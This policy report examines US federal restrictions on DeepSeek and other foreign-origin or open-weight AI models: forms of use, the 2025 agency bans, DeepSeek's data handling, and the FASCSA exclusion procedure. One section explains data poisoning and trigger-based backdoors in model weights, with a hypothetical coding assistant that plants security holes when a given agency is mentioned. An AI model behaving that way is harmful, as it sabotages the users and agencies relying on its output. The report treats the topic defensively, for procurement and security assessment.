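# Restricting Foreign-Origin and Open-Weight AI Models in US Federal Systems

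## In what forms does a foreign AI model reach a federal system?

Since January 2025, the US government has restricted the use of some foreign AI on its own computer systems. Most of the restrictions concern DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company owned by the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer. The Navy, NASA and the Pentagon's network agency all barred or blocked DeepSeek between 24 and 31 January 2025, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts. In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security extended a ban to civilian agencies generally, according to *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026).

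It isn't obvious what a ban on foreign AI models covers, because the same model can be used in different ways. DeepSeek runs a chatbot, but it also gives away the models behind it, which anyone can run without dealing with the company. An employee who types a question into DeepSeek's website sends it to a Chinese company. If the employee instead uses a copy of the model on a government computer, the question stays on that computer, but the copy may contain faults that someone planted deliberately. The rest of this report considers which of these risks a country-of-origin rule addresses.

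### Models, weights and hubs

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question (a prompt), into an output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, explains in its report on open models that the output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. The developer trains the model by running it on a very large number of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. A large language model has billions of weights. A programmer can work out what ordinary software will do by reading it line by line, but nobody can yet do that reliably with the weights of a large model.

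Some developers keep their weights on their own servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NTIA notes that people can alter an open-weight model in ways its developer never intended, and that the developer cannot take the weights back or see what users do with them. It adds that users can run the model on hardware they choose without sharing any data with the developer.

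Altering a model costs far less than training one. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on new examples, merge it with other models, quantize it by storing its weights at lower precision to save space, or prune it by removing some of its weights. They can also distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. Models made in any of these ways are called derived models. Amazon, for example, offers distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 model alongside the original. People share originals and derived models on public download sites called hubs, and the best known is Hugging Face. A hub can delete a model, but not the copies people have already downloaded, and a developer can release a model without using a hub. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator.

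### Exposed prompts and altered weights

Data exposure is one of two separate risks when an agency uses someone else's model. Whoever runs the model receives the prompts, and federal employees may put contracts, personnel records or unpublished code into them. The severity of this risk depends on who operates the server and which government can compel that operator to hand over the data it holds, not on the model's weights.

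The other is that the weights may produce harmful output wherever they run. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's technical standards, has published a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025), whose terms include poisoning, backdoor and trigger. Poisoning means placing harmful examples in the training data so that the trained model learns unwanted behaviour. According to a NIST slide presentation by Vassilev, poisoning about 0.001 per cent of the data, or one part in 100,000, can be enough. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or condition, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code but leave a security hole whenever the prompt mentions a certain agency's software. Testers who do not know the trigger will probably see only sound code.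 Researchers have deliberately built backdoored models, so the technique is real, but that alone is no evidence that any published model contains a backdoor.

Malware in a model's file is ordinary hostile code, packaged with the weights, that can attack the computer running them. Security software has long scanned for such code. A model with a backdoor in its weights doesn't have to contain any. It produces text, and the damage depends on what people and other programs do with that text.

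Because inspecting a model settles so few questions, its provenance matters a great deal. Provenance is the record of who made the model, what they made it from, and who has handled it since. For a model on a hub, that record can be long. A Chinese company might train the original, a hobbyist in another country fine-tune it, someone else quantize and upload the result, and a contractor in Virginia download that copy. Each of them could have changed the weights.

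### Five forms of use

A foreign model can reach a federal user in five main ways, and the answers to three security questions depend on which one is used.

| Form of use | Who sees the prompts? | Who can change the model after approval? | Who could have altered the weights beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or website | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| The developer's API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
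| The same weights on a US company's cloud | The cloud company's systems, but not the developer | The cloud company | The developer, and anyone who handled the files before the cloud company did |
| Weights on an agency's own or disconnected machines | The agency | The agency | The developer, the maker of any derived version, and whoever supplied the copy |
| Another vendor's product with a derived model inside | The vendor, and any company that hosts the model for it | The vendor | The original developer, the vendor, and anyone in between |

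An outsider who slips poisoned examples into the developer's training data belongs in the last column of every row.

A foreign model can reach a federal system through **the developer's app or website**, which is what most people picture when they hear of a DeepSeek ban. Prompts go to the developer's servers, and the weights stay there. Without access to the weights, an agency cannot directly confirm that today's model is the one it reviewed last month. The developer can replace the model overnight or serve a different version to some users.

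An agency's own software can send requests to the model through **the developer's API**. The developer has the same access and control as with its app, but the traffic may be much heavier because a program can forward every document in a queue without anyone deciding to share it. Blocking the developer's addresses on the agency's network can stop requests from machines on that network, but deleting the app from government phones does not.

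**A US company's cloud.** Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, American companies can run its models on their own servers, and both Microsoft and Amazon have offered R1 this way. Microsoft says that it hosts all the models on its AI platform itself and that they don't connect to their developers while running. Its documentation describes Microsoft as the data processor for prompts and outputs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that it shares neither inputs nor outputs with any model provider. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are also commitments to paying customers. If they hold, the developer in China learns nothing from the prompts.

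Moving a model's weights to a server in Virginia does not change them. Microsoft scans its most prominent models before release for malware, known vulnerabilities, backdoors and tampering, and for R1 it also had experts take the software apart and attack it. Its examples of signs of a backdoor are arbitrary code execution and network calls, but a trigger that only changes what the model writes would cause neither. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan catches everything and advises customers to rely above all on their own trust in a model's provider. Under that advice, the provider's nationality can still matter even where the provider never sees a prompt.

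**The agency's own machines.** Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, runs a service that lets scientists use AI models on the laboratory's own hardware, including its Aurora supercomputer (Nextgov/FCW, *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*, 2026). In December 2025, documentation from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) listed Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. By July 2026, ALCF's *AI Inference* page gave models from Google, Meta and OpenAI as its examples. Alibaba does not receive the prompts that scientists send to a Qwen model on such a machine, and it cannot change the laboratory's copy of the model.

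An agency can go further and run the weights on a computer with no outside connection, so that data has no network path out, whatever the model produces. This does not undo anything someone did to the weights before the download, or protect against bad advice or flawed code that a person carries away and uses. The developer also cannot recall or repair the copy, so the agency has to find and fix any fault itself.

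**A foreign model can arrive inside another vendor's product.** An agency may buy a help-desk system or a coding tool without knowing that it runs partly on a Chinese model. The best recent evidence of this comes from private business. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China jointly reported that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

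Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of Chinese models helps explain why such models are hard to track. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, and it estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. The committees accepted that hosting the models in the United States makes it much less likely that users' data will go straight to China, and they noted that spending can be a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. A supplier to a federal agency could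 build its product the same way, leaving the agency with an invoice from an American firm and no document that mentions the model.

Country of origin therefore matters for different reasons depending on how an agency uses the model. If the agency uses the developer's app or API, origin affects which government can demand the prompts and pressure the company to change the model. If the agency runs the weights on a disconnected machine, origin matters only for what the developer may have done before release. A rule based on the developer's nationality will also miss an American model that a hobbyist or criminal tampered with and uploaded.

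### How a system gets permission to run

Before a federal system goes into use, a senior official must accept its security risk in writing. This authorization to operate (ATO) is one step of NIST's Risk Management Framework, the government's general procedure for managing security risk. The official must decide whether the risk to the agency, other organisations, individuals and the nation is acceptable, and NIST (2021) includes supply-chain risk in that judgement. The staff responsible for the system give the official an executive summary, a security and privacy plan, the assessors' reports, and a dated plan for fixing known weaknesses. The official then approves or denies the authorization, as NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) sets out. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the chief information officer makes the decision.

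The authorizing official approves a whole system, and the model is one component of it. This works fairly well for weights on an agency's own machines, because assessors can examine a fixed file together with the software around it. It works less well for the developer's API, because the developer can change the model after the official has signed. An employee who opens a chatbot in a browser may never have asked for authorization.

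Agencies are also under pressure to authorize software faster. *Outpaced*, Katherine Carroll's August 2026 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the authorization process as a major barrier to getting software to the military and relays complaints that it is slow and duplicative. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported that the Army opened Project Gatekeeper in October 2026 to automate much of the security testing in a process that often takes months. Army officials say they are not lowering the security requirements.

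### Civilian, defence and intelligence systems

Several officials share authority over the security of federal information systems. Under Title 44 of the U.S. Code, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees information security policy across agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security administers that policy for civilian systems and can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them. The Secretary of Defense takes over the OMB director's main policy powers for Pentagon systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission. The Director of National Intelligence has the same role for comparable intelligence systems.

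A further category, the national security system, spans these departments. The U.S. Code defines it to include systems whose use involves intelligence, code-making and code-breaking for national security, command of military forces, or weapons, as well as systems critical to military or intelligence missions and systems that hold classified information. A payroll or logistics system does not qualify merely because a mission depends on it. The head of each agency that runs a national security system is responsible for protecting it, while OMB has little more than general oversight of compliance and a duty to report to Congress.

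Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek carries a release date of 24 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that October. It does not apply to national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian departments can have such systems too, so the order can require a department to remove a DeepSeek model from its office network while a copy of the same file on its classified network comes under separate rules.

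## What did agencies ban in 2025, and what was known about DeepSeek's service?

In late January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's App Store, and within about a week several federal bodies had restricted it. With no government-wide rule, each body wrote its own email or memo, or changed its network settings. These restrictions are all called "DeepSeek bans", but some covered only a website and at least one covered the model in any form.

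### The bans of January to March 2025

The Navy acted first, telling staff in an email of 24 January to "refrain from downloading, installing, or using the DeepSeek model in any capacity", whether for work or privately. Inside Government Contracts reported that the Navy cited "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". The Navy objected when CNBC described the email as a ban on DeepSeek. Commander Tim Hawkins, a spokesman, told Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper for the US military, that the email only reminded sailors of a standing rule against publicly accessible, open-source AI programs, and that DeepSeek was the latest example. Hawkins traced the reminder to a memo of September 2023, in which the Navy cautioned against using AI in operations before anyone had investigated and approved its security. The Navy also warned in the memo that AI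 models save all prompts. That is a fair warning about a hosted chatbot, but a downloaded copy saves prompts only if the person running it sets it up that way.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block DeepSeek's website late on 28 January. By then, Defense Department employees had been connecting work computers to Chinese servers for at least two days, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report that relies partly on unnamed officials. Some employees could still reach the site the next day.

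Two other routes to DeepSeek also remained open. Military personnel had been downloading an earlier release of its code to their workstations since the autumn of 2024, and security teams had not objected because the connection to China wasn't clear to them. Some of the services now began searching individual machines for the code. Meanwhile, thousands of Defense Department staff were using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised software platform. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said the platform did not connect them directly to Chinese servers. In a February letter, four senators asked the Pentagon how many employees had connected to Chinese servers and whether those servers had been able to extract sensitive information (Office of Senator Budd, 2025).

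Around 30 January, the chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives told congressional offices that DeepSeek was under review and "currently unauthorized for official House use", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US congressional offices warned not to use DeepSeek, Axios reports*. Staff could not install it on House phones, computers or tablets. California Insider's *House Offices Warned to Not Use DeepSeek* reported that a device that already had it would have limited access to House systems until the user removed it. The officer warned that attackers were already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software.

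On 31 January, NASA's chief AI officer sent all personnel a memo barring DeepSeek's "products and services" from government equipment and from any work involving NASA data. NASA's security centre also blocked access to DeepSeek from the agency's machines. The memo cited concern that DeepSeek's servers "operate outside of the United States", according to CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China’s DeepSeek* (2025).

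Other civilian departments blocked DeepSeek with less publicity, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, published in June 2025. The Department of Agriculture blocked it on 28 January with a Microsoft security product, which it also uses to block other public AI sites based on Microsoft's risk ratings. It had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January. The Transportation Department followed on 30 January, though it initially had some trouble blocking all the web addresses. The Energy Department also blocked DeepSeek in January. In March, its chief information officer barred DeepSeek from department equipment and from personal devices that connect to its networks, with conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories.

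Some Commerce Department bureaus sent their bans by mass email. One told staff that access to DeepSeek was "broadly prohibited" on all government-furnished equipment, and told them not to download, view or access "any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek". Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, reported the message on 17 March. By then many states had also acted, including Texas, which barred DeepSeek and other Chinese AI apps from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia, which banned DeepSeek from theirs in February.

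### Which forms of use the wording covers

The table below shows how the five best-documented bans, read literally, apply to the five forms of use. The agencies may have applied them more narrowly.

| Ban | DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek's API | US company's cloud | Agency's own machines | Another vendor's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DISA block | Website | Only if DISA also blocked the API's address | No | No | No, unless it connects to a blocked address |
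| House notice | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| NASA memo | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Commerce email | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

The Navy's wording is the broadest because it names the model. A sailor who ran R1 on a laptop with no network connection, or on Microsoft's servers, would still be using "the DeepSeek model". So would someone whose help-desk software included the model, perhaps without their knowledge. DISA's block is the narrowest. It blocks web addresses, so it did not affect Ask Sage or copies already on workstations.

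NASA's memo is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's weights are arguably one of its "products", so the ban could cover a copy on a NASA computer. But the stated reason for the ban, that DeepSeek's servers are outside the United States, doesn't apply to a copy that never contacts those servers. An engineer who wanted to run R1 on a NASA machine would have had to ask whether the memo allowed it. The House notice is also ambiguous, because "DeepSeek" can mean the company, the app or the model.

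Commerce's phrase "related to DeepSeek" is broad enough to include a downloaded model, and probably also an American cloud company's page offering R1. But the ban covers only government-furnished equipment, so it doesn't apply to a contractor's own server or an employee's personal phone.

### Why the agencies needed no supply-chain law

Title 44 of the U.S. Code makes the head of each executive agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems in proportion to the risk. The chief information officer normally does this work, which routinely includes deciding which programs employees may install and which websites they may open from the office network. The House of Representatives is not an executive agency, but its administrative officer has similar control over House devices.

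This authority does not depend on where the software comes from. By June 2025 the House officer had also banned WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta, from staff devices. The officer had at least partially banned Microsoft Copilot and told offices to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

The government uses supply-chain law to exclude a company from federal purchasing, which affects the company and every contractor that relies on its products. Agencies could deal with a free app that employees had found on their own more simply, by issuing an instruction and changing a network setting. A former Treasury Department official told FedScoop that the department did not need to name DeepSeek because its existing IT supply chain would have kept the app out.

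An agency's authority covers only its own machines, however. NASA could not bind the Navy, and neither could decide what a contractor ran on its own servers except through the contract. An agency can also drop such a ban as easily as it imposed it. No central office knew the full extent of DeepSeek use. According to a former White House AI official, the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, part of OMB, informally asked several agencies whether they were using DeepSeek, and nothing significant came of it. A rule for every agency had to come from Congress or from an official with power over other agencies' systems, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security, who used that power in 2026.

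### The No DeepSeek on Government Devices bill

Two members of the House intelligence committee, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood, proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. Their bill resembled the existing federal policy on TikTok, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. OMB would write standards requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek from their information technology. A companion Senate bill gave OMB 60 days to write the standards and required exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Agencies that used an exception would have to document how they were reducing the risk.

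U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service developed or provided by High Flyer or an entity it owns. This clearly includes the app and probably the website and the API. The definition fits other forms of use poorly, because Amazon provides the service when it runs R1 for a customer, and a file of weights on a laboratory's computer is arguably not an application.

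The reference to High Flyer creates another difficulty. The House Select Committee on China, which examined Chinese corporate filings, found that High-Flyer's link to DeepSeek is less direct than the ownership commonly described. On paper, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owns 99 per cent of DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, controls DeepSeek through a majority stake in that partnership and through other companies. The committee treats DeepSeek and High-Flyer as legally distinct firms that operate as one. A lawyer could therefore argue that a successor product from DeepSeek itself does not come from "an entity owned by High Flyer".

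The bill went to the House Oversight Committee on 7 February 2025 and was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*. A coalition of 21 state attorneys general had urged Congress to legislate. If neither chamber acts, both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### What DeepSeek says about users' data, and what Chinese law allows

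The sponsors' main argument was about data. In a March 2025 letter to state governors, Gottheimer and LaHood wrote that DeepSeek's users were unknowingly sharing contracts, documents and financial records with the Chinese Communist Party. This claim has two parts, that the data goes to China and that the Chinese state then gets it.

DeepSeek (2025) confirms in its privacy policy, updated on 14 February 2025, that it stores the information it collects on servers in China and may share it with law enforcement and other public authorities when it believes in good faith that it needs to. The information includes what users type, their internet addresses and their device identifiers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* pointed out that an early version of the policy also listed the rhythm of a user's keystrokes. Other chatbot companies collect much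 of the same information, but DeepSeek differs in storing it in China.

DeepSeek still collects, processes and stores personal data in China, according to its policy of 10 February 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). Its sister companies may now also use the data to train AI models. Neither this policy nor the earlier version covers apps that outside developers build on DeepSeek's API, because those developers are responsible for their own users' data. An agency could therefore buy a tool from an American vendor, read the vendor's privacy policy, and still send prompts to China without knowing it. To find out, it would have to ask which model the tool calls and where that model runs.

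Whether the state then gets the data depends on Chinese law and how officials apply it. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017, obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned American businesses that China's recent laws give its government more access to and control over companies and data in the country. CNA, a US research organisation, says the legal definition of information related to national security is broad enough for commercial data to become a state secret.

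These laws establish what Chinese authorities can demand, but the select committee cites no case in which DeepSeek gave users' prompts to a Chinese security agency. Such a request would probably be secret, so the lack of a known case is weak reassurance. For an agency that holds personnel files and unpublished contracts, the legal power alone is a good reason to keep employees off the service.

### What outside investigators found

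In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing subdomains and checked them for open ports beyond the two that websites normally use. Two unusual ports led to a database that required no password. A simple query listed its tables, one of which held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, with chat histories and secret keys in plain text. Wiz says it found the database within minutes and that DeepSeek secured it promptly once told.

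Wiz's researchers deliberately did no more than list the database's contents. They warned that an attacker might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it, but they did not test this. Their account doesn't establish whether anyone else found the database first. It is solid evidence that DeepSeek, which had grown very quickly, was careless about security, and Wiz drew the same general lesson for AI start-ups from any country.

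NowSecure (2025), which sells security testing for mobile apps, published an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone and iPad app on 6 February. It ran the app on real devices, intercepted its network traffic, and used reverse-engineering tools to watch it encrypt and decrypt data. DeepSeek had turned off the iOS protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted. The app sent some registration and device details without encryption, so someone with access to the network could read or alter them. When the app did encrypt data, it sometimes used Triple DES, an outdated method, with a key written into the app. NowSecure also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a cache on the device, though an attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked device to do this.

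The details are less alarming than the summary. NowSecure lists prompts among the data at risk, but its examples of unencrypted traffic contain device and registration information. The chat addresses it recorded use HTTPS, the standard encrypted web connection. That suggests the prompts travelled encrypted to DeepSeek, which could read them on arrival. The information technology office at the University of Waterloo in Canada confirmed the missing encryption in its *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025). Pixel Envy's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek A.I. App for iOS* observed that NowSecure's most pressing concerns have little to do with the app's country of origin.

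One of NowSecure's findings does relate to origin, and it complicates NASA's reasoning. The app sent device data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. NowSecure traced one Volcengine address to a server in the United States registered to an American telecommunications company. It warns that a Chinese company may transfer or open data from China even when the server is in the United States. A rule based only on server location would miss this risk, so an agency also needs to know who controls the servers.

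South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which could question DeepSeek directly, made the firmest finding about users' prompts. It suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025. On 24 April it announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to several companies in China and the United States without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). One of them, the ByteDance affiliate Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices. DeepSeek told the commission that it did this to improve the user experience and had stopped sending prompts on 10 April, GDN Online reported.

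The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted immediately and appoint a representative in South Korea, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted part of this, revised its privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Italy's data protection authority had banned the service on 30 January after DeepSeek argued that European Union law did not apply to it, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). The Korean case shows that a regulator can get a hosted service to change some of its practices, but the regulator could not move the servers out of China.

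The House Select Committee on China published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April 2025. Its discussion of data relies mostly on existing sources, including NowSecure's findings and DeepSeek's own privacy policy. Its most serious addition to the evidence above is a link to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Feroot Security, a cybersecurity firm, had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connects to China Mobile. The committee concedes that the extent of any data transmission "remains unconfirmed", but in the next paragraph it asserts that DeepSeek's reliance on China Mobile ensures that Americans' data passes through networks the Chinese government controls. Feroot's finding justifies concern and further investigation, but it is not enough to support that claim.

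The committee went further still in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), claiming that DeepSeek "covertly funnels" Americans' data to the Communist Party. The report documents no delivery to the party. It cites DeepSeek's published policy as evidence of the transfer to China, so "covertly" seems inaccurate.

### Which risks end when someone else runs the weights

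Nearly all of this evidence is about servers and apps that DeepSeek operates. It does not apply to weights on a disconnected machine, because DeepSeek does not receive the prompts and so cannot leak them, pass them to Volcano Engine or hand them to the Chinese authorities. NowSecure suggested that organisations run the model on their own hardware or use a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. The head of the Korean commission called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged" as long as government agencies watched for security problems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*.

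Using an American cloud still leaves some exposure, because the cloud company could leave a database open, as DeepSeek did. Chinese law may also pose a risk, since CNA reads it as justifying demands for data or encryption keys from foreign firms that operate in China, and some American cloud companies operate there. That risk comes from the choice of cloud company and would be the same with an American model.

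Any faults in the weights themselves, including a backdoor if there is one, remain. NowSecure notes, for example, that DeepSeek's censorship of some political subjects stays in hosted and downloaded copies unless someone modifies the model. Wiz examined a DeepSeek database, NowSecure examined the app, and the Korean commission examined how the company handled data, so none of their findings show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

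The select committee recommended a federal procurement prohibition on AI models of Chinese origin, including their use on government devices. The ban would cover downloaded weights as well as DeepSeek's website, so it would apply even to a Qwen model on a disconnected laboratory machine. The committee's evidence about data flows supports keeping federal employees off the website, but a disconnected model sends no data out, so banning it would have to be justified by how the model behaves. On that point, the committee offered evidence of censorship but none of a backdoor.

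## How does the Federal Acquisition Security Council exclude a supplier?

The agencies that blocked DeepSeek in early 2025 could act only on their own machines. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets the government exclude a supplier from many agencies at once. Under the act, the interagency Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) investigates suppliers and recommends orders, and three senior officials decide whether to issue them. Congress designed the procedure for companies that sell technology to the government, so it fits less well when an employee downloads a model for free.

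### From the Kaspersky ban to a permanent council

The act followed federal bans on products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and Congress then wrote a wider ban into the defence act for fiscal 2018. That ban covers anything Kaspersky developed, even in part, and any product containing a Kaspersky component, according to *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten purchasing rules on supply-chain security.

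The Kaspersky ban covered only one supplier. On 21 December 2018 Congress created a general procedure for excluding suppliers in Title II of the SECURE Technology Act. The Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) published its final rule in August 2021. DoD, GSA and NASA (2023), which jointly issue the government's purchasing rules, added a contract clause that took effect in December 2023. The first public order appeared in September 2025, almost seven years after the act. Meanwhile, Congress kept banning products by name, including TikTok in 2022. The act expires at the end of 2033.

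A senior official from OMB chairs the council, which must meet at least quarterly. Title 41 of the U.S. Code also gives seats to the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Justice and Commerce, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The FBI, the National Security Agency, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) take part through their parent departments. The Energy Department, whose laboratories run open-weight models, has no permanent seat, though the chair can add other agencies.

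### What the law means by source, article and risk

A source is any non-federal supplier or potential supplier of products or services "at any tier", including a company that supplies a contractor's subcontractor. Payment is not part of the definition.

Covered articles include information technology, all cloud services, telecommunications equipment and services, and any product with embedded information technology. They also include the processing of controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive information that the government protects but does not classify. Information technology includes software, so the term probably covers a model's weights and the program that runs them.

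eCFR's *Part 201-1*, which contains the council's rule, defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a covered article, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate the article. The purpose must be to spy on, disrupt or manipulate the article's use or the information in it. A backdoor that someone planted in a model's weights would meet this definition. So would a hosted service that collected federal employees' prompts for a foreign government. The person responsible doesn't have to be foreign or work for the developer, so an American who tampered with a French model on a hub would also qualify. A model that writes insecure code because its developer trained it badly probably would not, since nobody has manipulated it.

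### How a case begins and what the council weighs

The council can open a case on its own initiative, at a member's referral, at the written request of an agency head, or on information from anyone it finds credible. Agencies must submit what they know when the council asks, and whenever they have a reasonable basis to conclude that a source or article poses a substantial risk. Companies and private researchers can volunteer information and mark it confidential. CISA collects the submissions, and a task force of technical experts from several agencies can help analyse them.

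The council's rule lists ten specific factors and a catch-all for anything else relevant. Several are technical, such as what data the article can reach, how easily an attacker could exploit it, and whether the software and the process used to build it are sound. Others concern the consequences for government missions and whether the supplier or the government could reduce the risk. Sending data outside the United States is a separate factor.

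The council also considers whether a foreign government owns, controls or influences the source, and whether a federal agency has identified that government's country as a foreign adversary. It can look at where the source does its research and manufacturing, its officers' personal and professional ties to foreign governments, and the laws of the countries where it operates, but no factor has a fixed weight.

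Both the act and the rule forbid an order "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership" if the supplier otherwise qualifies for federal contracts. This protection is narrow, because an order that cited a supplier's Chinese ownership, China's intelligence law and the supplier's servers in China would not rest on ownership alone. The council also doesn't have to find that a supplier has done harm, because the definition of risk covers what someone "may" do.

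### From recommendation to order

If the council recommends an order, it must identify the source or article precisely, state which agencies the order should cover, and summarise the risk assessment, including any significant contrary information. It must also discuss less intrusive measures and explain why they were not reasonably available. Where practicable, it describes what the supplier could do to get the council to withdraw the recommendation.

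The supplier then receives a notice with the criteria and as much of the evidence as national security and law enforcement interests permit. It has 30 days to object. The council can withdraw its recommendation, for example if the supplier has reduced the risk enough. Officials generally keep the notice confidential unless an order follows, so the public may never learn of cases the council dropped.

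The U.S. Code divides the power to issue orders among three officials:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security issues orders for civilian agencies.
- The Secretary of Defense issues orders for the Pentagon and for most national security systems.
- The Director of National Intelligence issues orders for the intelligence agencies and for systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a tightly controlled class of intelligence.

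Each official can reject the council's recommendation but cannot issue an order under this procedure without one. An exclusion order keeps a source or article out of new purchases, including purchases from subcontractors. A removal order requires agencies to remove an article from their information systems and can cover systems that contractors run for them. If the three officials' orders together cover the whole government, GSA and other agencies must remove the source from shared contracts.

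An agency can ask the issuing official for a permanent exception, or for one that lasts until it has had time to comply. It must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a critical mission, and describe any other steps it will take to reduce the risk. The officials must review every order at least once a year. They can narrow or rescind an order, but the rule does not let them widen one by amendment.

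A supplier has 60 days after it learns of the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. No other court can hear the case first, and the U.S. Code bars the usual bid protests. The court can strike down an order that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution, exceeds the official's authority, breaks the required procedure or lacks substantial support in the record. The judges can read classified evidence that the supplier never sees, so it could lose without knowing the main facts against it.

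### What contractors have to do

An order binds agencies directly, but contractors mostly encounter it through a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. The clause, *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), forbids a contractor to supply an excluded product to the government or use one in performing the contract. By default, Pentagon contracts follow the Secretary of Defense's orders and all other contracts follow Homeland Security's. A contracting officer can select other combinations of orders, including intelligence orders.

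Suppose a civilian agency's contractor runs a help-desk tool on an AI model, and Homeland Security excludes the model's developer halfway through the contract. The contractor must search SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, for the phrase "FASCSA order" at least every three months, so it might not notice the order for that long. It must then make a reasonable inquiry into whether it has supplied or used anything from the excluded source. The contractor has to look for information it already has, but it doesn't have to conduct an audit.

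A contractor that identifies the model has three business days to report the product, its supplier, brand and model number to the contracting officer. Within another ten business days, it must explain what it had done to keep such products out and what it will do in future. Reporting the model does not itself end the contractor's right to use it. An order issued after the agency invited bids becomes binding only when the contracting officer adds it to the contract. Under the rewritten rules, the officer should do this within six months of the agency deciding that the contract needs changing, but an officer who misses the deadline only has to record why.

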